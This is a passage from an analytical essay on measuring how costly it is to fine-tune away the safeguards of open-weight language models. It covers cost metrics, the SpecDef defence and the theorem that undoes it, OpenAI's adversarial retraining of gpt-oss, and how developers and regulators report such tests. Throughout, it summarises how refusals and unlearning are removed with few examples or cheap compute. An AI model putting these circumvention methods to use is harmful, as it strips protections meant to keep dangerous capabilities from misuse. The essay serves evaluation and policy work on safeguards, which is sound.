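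Still, the experiment shows that a step count partly depends on how the model happens to be written down. Rosati and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee that take this into account. An "attack-relative" certificate gives a minimum number of steps for one specified attack. A "robust" certificate gives a minimum that holds for every attack in a stated family, and lists the work needed for any preparation separately. If the family includes rewriting the model, the minimum must hold even if the attacker first rewrites it into the version that takes the fewest steps to modify.

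### Steps, tokens, dollars and effort

Two testers who agree on which attacks to try can still disagree about which defence is stronger. Imagine two defences, P and Q, on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with 500 tokens per example and the same assumptions about computing costs as the earlier invented example. An attack on P takes 1,000 steps of 4 examples each and works once in 20 attempts. An attack on Q takes 300 steps of 64 examples each, works every time, and can reuse the same 100 examples throughout.

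| What it takes to break the defence | P | Q | Stronger defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one run | 1,000 | 300 | P |
| Tokens in one run | 2 million | 9.6 million | Q |
| Computing cost of one run | $0.30 | $1.44 | Q |
| Expected cost including failures | $6.00 | $1.44 | P |
| Different examples needed | 4,000 | 100 | P |

Each developer could publish a true figure that makes its own defence look better. Comparing models of different sizes makes this problem worse, because a training step on a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much compute as the same step here, even if the defence is no better.

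Time is an especially poor unit because it depends on how many processors the attacker uses. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two processors, but an attacker who rented 64 could in principle finish in about half an hour for much the same price. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts that price at about $200. "Withstands 10,000 steps" and "withstands $200" describe the same result but would probably give a legislator very different impressions.

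Some researchers try to avoid choosing a single stopping point. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and summarises the results as a "tamper resistance integral". This uses more of the evidence than testing only before and after. But two models can have the same integral even if one gets slightly worse throughout and the other stays safe for a long time and then collapses. Researchers also still have to decide whether to measure the run in steps or dollars.

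Effort is the hardest part of a budget to measure, and not only in AI. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023), a survey of methods for protecting programs against tampering, found that researchers often measured a protection's overhead but seldom its strength, because they had no established methods for measuring strength. According to the survey, one standard method probably could not suit every kind of protection.

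For language models, any measure of effort will also go out of date. According to the forum post, AI agents are getting better at the engineering work of fine-tuning. Next year, an agent may be able to remove a safeguard that takes an expert to remove today.

### Is data the real obstacle?

If computing is so cheap, finding training data might be the hard part. That seems to depend on whether the attacker wants to remove a refusal or teach the model something it doesn't know.

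For refusals, data is hardly an obstacle, since ten harmful examples can be enough and the safe model itself can supply them.

Recovering hidden knowledge doesn't take much data either. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading "unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget something, with as few as ten unrelated examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that it was supposed to remember, and it recovered most of what it was supposed to have forgotten, so a limit on harmful data would not have stopped that attack.

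Data matters more for a filtered model, because it never learned the dangerous material. But a claim based on how hard that material is to obtain would be about how well people guard it, which testing the model can't establish.

### Can a developer guarantee slow retraining?

To promise that an attack will require at least a certain budget, a developer needs a theorem. In their February paper, Rosati and colleagues look for one by controlling how fast a model can learn after release.

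Like the defences that came before BECON, their method relies on a narrow valley whose steep walls force training to take small steps. Suppose the floor has a curvature of 1 and the walls have a curvature of L. Training diverges if the step size is above 2/L. With L = 10,000, the step size has to stay below 0.0002, so each step covers less than 0.02% of the remaining distance along the floor, and covering half the distance takes about 3,500 steps. If L were 1, a single step of size 1 would cover the whole distance.

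SpecDef, a defence by Rosati and colleagues, rewrites a model's weights so that the training loss curves more sharply, without changing the model's answers. It does this by increasing singular values, which measure how much a weight matrix can stretch its input. Rosati and colleagues prove that larger singular values raise a lower limit on the loss's sharpest curvature, provided certain parts of the network line up well enough. Standard results link sharper curvature to slower training. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

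The guarantee covers people who use ordinary training methods on the model as released, without trying to get around the defence. In the experiments, strong enough defence settings made training break the model at every step size tested. Before any training, the defended model scored within about one percentage point of the original on general tests. The defence could help prevent a company from accidentally removing the model's refusals, because routine fine-tuning would visibly fail first.

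But it would fail for harmless purposes too, since SpecDef blocks all training. That violates the optional trainability condition for immunization. SpecDef also doesn't guarantee a minimum number of steps, because the standard results give the worst-case training speed for a whole class of error surfaces, and a particular run can go faster. With weak settings, SpecDef even sped up some training.

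Against an informed attacker, Rosati and colleagues prove a limit on their own approach. They assume:

- a feed-forward network, in which each layer passes its output to the next
- training data of limited size, so that no input is arbitrarily large
- functions between the weight matrices that don't amplify differences much, and whose first two derivatives don't either

Under these assumptions, only changes to the weight matrices can steepen the error surface without limit while keeping the model's answers the same. If the largest singular value in any of those matrices is M, an attacker willing to train a model about k times as large can reduce it to the kth root of M. The result extends to other common designs under further technical conditions.

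The model size an attacker needs grows much more slowly than M, which the defender sets. If M is a million, a model twice as large brings it down to a thousand, and one six times as large brings it down to ten. To make the attacker need a model twelve times as large to reach ten, the defender would have to raise M to a trillion.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on a small model with 360 million parameters, whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps. At the strongest setting they tried, undoing the defence required about ten times as many parameters as the defended model had. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If ten steps were still enough, the attack would take 75 seconds instead of 27.

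The theorem shows what is sufficient for the attacker, so it too gives only an upper limit on resistance. Rosati and colleagues think an attack that needs a smaller budget is unlikely, but they don't rule one out. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that work other than by slowing training. For these, the researchers suggest looking at special hardware and encryption, though both would change what it means to release a model openly.

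### If every model fails eventually, is the index trivial?

With a large enough modification budget, somebody can make any model harmful. A critic could say that a claim tied to a budget only restates this fact and adds a number.

The number becomes informative when compared with the attacker's alternatives. Somebody who wants a harmful model can remove this model's safeguards, train a similar model from scratch, or use another model that is already available. A safeguard can therefore add protection only up to the cost of the cheapest alternative:

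useful resistance = the smaller of B* and the cost of the cheapest alternative

Training the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would cost about $2.25 million. If removing its refusals costs $12 and no comparable model is available without them, a better safeguard could raise the attacker's costs almost 200,000-fold before training a new model became cheaper. But if an equally capable "uncensored" model is free to download, the safeguard's useful resistance is close to zero, however well it does in tests.

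Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. They would require the most intensive testing for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones, and much lighter checks for a model well behind them. They also recognise that, under this approach, each release can look acceptable compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing. A developer who compares a new model only with its latest rival can always point out that the rival is nearly as dangerous.

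The cost of training from scratch is also falling. The forum post uses estimates from the research group Epoch that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and that hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these make the same performance about 4.2 times cheaper every year. At that rate, a model that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $135,000 in three years. Even a perfect safeguard couldn't protect against someone with a larger budget than that, because they could train an equivalent model from scratch.

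If the cost of removing a safeguard fell at the same rate, it would have to start at about $740,000 to stay above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improved, it would have to start at about $27,000. The higher figure is uncertain because, according to the post, progress in algorithms comes in jumps. The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models cost $200, but according to the post, that figure is for a small model, and nobody has published measurements of how resistance changes with model size.

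The comparison with alternatives addresses the objection that the claim is trivial, but it makes the claim harder to maintain, because a developer has to track other people's models and prices as well as its own model's weights.

### If refusals fail at almost any budget, is the index idle?

The opposite objection is that the budget is already known. If removing refusals costs a few dollars for practically every open-weight model, stating a budget doesn't help anyone tell the models apart.

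To a reader of a safety report, a refusal score of 98% may sound like protection against criminals. Adding "we removed these refusals for $3" makes clear that the score describes what ordinary users will see and should carry little weight in a decision about attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Tse and colleagues point out that safety training is the only one of the developer's safeguards that still applies once the weights are public, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training lasts.

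The objection is reasonable when applied to elaborate measurement. If removing a model's refusals costs between 20 cents and $20, hardly any release decision will depend on the exact figure. A developer could report in one sentence that the refusals are cheap to remove and spend the rest of the testing money on finding out what the model can do without them. A precise figure is worth measuring when a developer claims to have built a lasting safeguard, because that claim could change a decision.

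Small budgets can also distinguish between models when the concern is accidental damage. The 400 harmless conversations that ruined two probe-trained models left Llama 3 8B Instruct as safe as before. All three would probably fail against a determined attacker, but a company that wants to fine-tune one of them for customer service has good reason to prefer Llama.

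## What do developers and regulators report about modified models?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it. No other developer seems to have published as full an account of attacking its own open-weight model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe two kinds of "malicious fine-tuning". One removes a model's refusals, and the other also trains it to be good at something dangerous.

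After one extra round of training that rewarded compliance, the model refused almost no unsafe prompts and could still match its old scores on general tests.

The second kind took more work. For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and trained it on several sets of questions, some built with outside experts. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and a browser, trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, and blocked websites that contained the solutions. They used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

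Their assumed attacker was a skilled team that could gather specialised data and spend "7 figures USD in GPU hours", but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They gave the figure as an example of a high budget, and their main text doesn't say what the actual runs cost. At the $4.50 an hour used in the earlier examples, the 2.1 million hours of processor time that went into gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $9.5 million, so a seven-figure budget could be anywhere from about a tenth of the original training cost to all of it. The upper part of that range is above the European Commission's one-third threshold, which the law firm Skadden (2025) expects fine-tuning to reach only rarely.

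On a set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The retrained model stayed below the expert standard at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even with training data aimed at that weakness.

The modification made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, none of the models completed a task without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could perhaps afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but somebody would probably notice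 them on a live system.

### What the tests supported

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3, one of its closed models, was below High in both biology and cybersecurity. After adversarial retraining, gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored below it on the rest. It never beat o3 in cybersecurity. So if o3 was below High, the retrained gpt-oss probably was too.

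The researchers also looked at what the release would add to the models anyone could already download. Retrained gpt-oss was generally slightly stronger in biology than other open-weight models. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had not retrained the rival models, which probably exaggerates the lead. When the researchers compared the models as released, another open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

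According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but they don't present the results as the whole basis for it.

This was, in effect, a budget-indexed claim. In the earlier notation, OpenAI replaced the harmfulness score h with a measure of capability and set the threshold φ at High. The claim hardly needs a utility constraint, since a model damaged by its training would score badly on capability anyway. But it covers only the modifications that OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better: their own datasets were small, their tools for running the model were basic, and they had not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out of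 the original training data. They also tested a near-final checkpoint, so M was not quite the model that people downloaded.

OpenAI's researchers had removed the refusals themselves, and OpenAI released the model because it judged that the remaining capabilities added little risk. That argument doesn't depend on refusals lasting, so Microsoft's later success in removing them with a single prompt doesn't weaken it. Microsoft's result does show how easily the refusals could be removed, which OpenAI's argument left out. Wallace and colleagues mention that models might differ in how easy they are to fine-tune, which their evaluation scores don't capture.

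It gets harder to argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are weak as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. By July 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, was assessing Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. It judged the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

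### Have other developers run such tests?

Casper and colleagues checked what developers reported about the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. They read the technical report for the most popular new model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025. The table shows what they found about two kinds of safety work, careful selection of training data and tests of tampering.

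| Model family | Developer | Data selection for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | A paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
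| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues reviewed image and video generators, chosen because people often use them to make deepfakes, and found no reported tampering tests for those either.

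A developer marked "no mention" may still have run tests. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may not use these techniques, may use them without reporting it, or may lack effective ones. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, which has done badly in independent tests. It is much less plausible for tampering tests, because removing a model's refusals and measuring what it does next takes few resources and is well understood.

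At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has since joined OpenAI by testing fine-tuned versions of its model, Inkling. But a wider review suggests that this is still unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed a set of evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four of those practices. One family met all four, and most met none. This result isn't a count of tampering tests, because a family could report them without meeting all four practices.

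CAISI, a government body, finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release and called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Among other things, the safeguards allowed the model to help develop software exploits. An attacker who wants that kind of help doesn't need to remove any safeguards, so the required modification budget is zero.

### Scores before and after safeguards

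*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at FAR.AI, proposes that companies publish two sets of results for each model. Post-mitigation results describe the model with its refusal training and any filters in place. Pre-mitigation results describe a version that refuses nothing. Often no such version exists, because developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. The company would then have to make one for the test.

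Either set of results can mislead without the other, so Bowen and colleagues set out four cases that combine them:

- **Harmless and refuses reliably.** The model is probably safe to offer online or to release openly.
- **Harmless but refuses poorly.** Release may still be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model.
- **Dangerous but refuses reliably.** The company may be able to offer restricted access online. It should not release the weights, and it needs very reliable safeguards before selling fine-tuning.
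- **Dangerous and refuses poorly.** The company needs stronger safeguards before any kind of release.

The two sets of results resemble a report at two modification budgets. The post-mitigation score is the result at a budget of zero, H(0). The pre-mitigation score approximates the result an attacker would get by modifying the model just enough to remove its refusals.

These before-and-after reports omit the cost of modifying the model. Two models could both refuse 98% of dangerous requests and have equally dangerous underlying capabilities, but stripping the refusals might cost $2 for one and $50,000 for the other. Their reports would look identical. The difference may not matter much for open release, because altered copies spread, but it would matter to a company deciding whether to let customers fine-tune the model.

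An attacker could make a model more dangerous than its pre-mitigation score indicates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that people can get around data filtering and unlearning by fine-tuning a model on the missing knowledge. Testing a version that differs only in never refusing would not reveal this risk. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss went further than the proposal because they covered the released model, a version without refusals, and versions with extra training in a dangerous field.

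Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports and found that testing practices varied a lot. OpenAI gave detailed results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but didn't say how often that version refused. Google's results on dangerous capabilities covered only Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta published one sentence on those risks for Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them access only to those versions.

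The EU has since adopted something close to the proposal. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, covers the most advanced ones. Companies that sign up to it must compare a model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when "fully elicited", meaning after testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. They must also give enough independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed. Companies send the comparison to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

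### Three ways into a closed model

For a closed model, the modification budget depends mainly on how the attacker gets in. Bowen and colleagues describe three routes:

| Access | What the attacker can change | Who limits the changes | Do the company's filters still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Nothing in the weights | The company | Yes |
| Fine-tuning service | The weights, by submitting examples | The company | Yes, if it applies them to customised models |
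| Stolen weights | Anything | Nobody | No |

With prompts alone, the modification budget is zero, but the test still has to include people who try hard to trick the model.

A company's limits on fine-tuning protect its model only if they are strict and hard to evade. Bowen and colleagues reported that Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restrictions on the training data, and they cite research in which attackers got past the screening on other services. If a company sells fine-tuning but publishes only a refusal score for the original model, that score doesn't cover the fine-tuned versions that some of its customers use.

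If someone steals a model's weights, the modification budget is whatever the thief can spend, and anyone capable of stealing from a leading company may have plenty. The company's claim then depends on how hard the weights are to steal and how hard the model is to modify afterwards. If the model is easy to modify, the claim depends almost entirely on preventing theft. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, recommends that a company develop a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

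Testing models without safeguards adds to this problem. To publish a pre-mitigation score, a company needs a version that refuses nothing, and Bowen and colleagues warn that keeping such versions makes a break-in more dangerous. Anyone who stole one would need no modification budget, because the safeguards would already be absent.

Under the EU code, companies must name the kinds of attackers their security should keep out, including insiders and outside criminals. They may skip the security requirements for a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption follows the same logic as useful resistance.

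### Budgets in frameworks and official guidance

Many developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU code. In OpenAI's framework, the threshold for High biological capability is about helping novices, but when OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed a skilled team with a seven-figure budget. Both assumptions make sense for an open-weight model, because a skilled team can retrain it and novices can then download the result.

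The EU code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and lists fine-tuning attacks as one of two examples. It also requires testers to have "adequate compute budgets" and to be at least as good at bringing out a model's capabilities as the relevant "misuse actors". These rules don't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard should withstand, how much a tester should try, or how much compute is adequate. The code does describe at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

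So each company decides which attacker to test against. One signatory might prepare for an amateur with a rented processor, and another for a professional team. Both could say that they had matched the attacker's abilities, even if one had spent a thousand times as much on the test. The AI Office should at least be able to see the difference, because companies must tell it what access and other resources their testers had. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. A cheaper way to strip the model's refusals seems an obvious example.

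The testing recommendations in NIST's draft don't include a figure either, but they give more detail on how to choose one. NIST recommends that developers compare their testers' expertise, resources and time with those of a realistic attacker. Developers can make up for any shortfall by giving the testers extra access or an easier task. NIST also recommends trying each level of access, from a limited online service to the weights, to find the lowest level at which the testers succeed. That would measure the access part of a modification budget, but not the cost.

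There are reasons not to write a number into official guidance. NIST points out that misuse depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, and that a company may be unable to imitate them accurately. A figure that suits a small model could be far too low for a large one. Even so, a developer should state the budget it used. NIST's draft suggests recording each testing team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time. If the team failed, that record would already contain most of the information needed for a claim tied to a modification budget.
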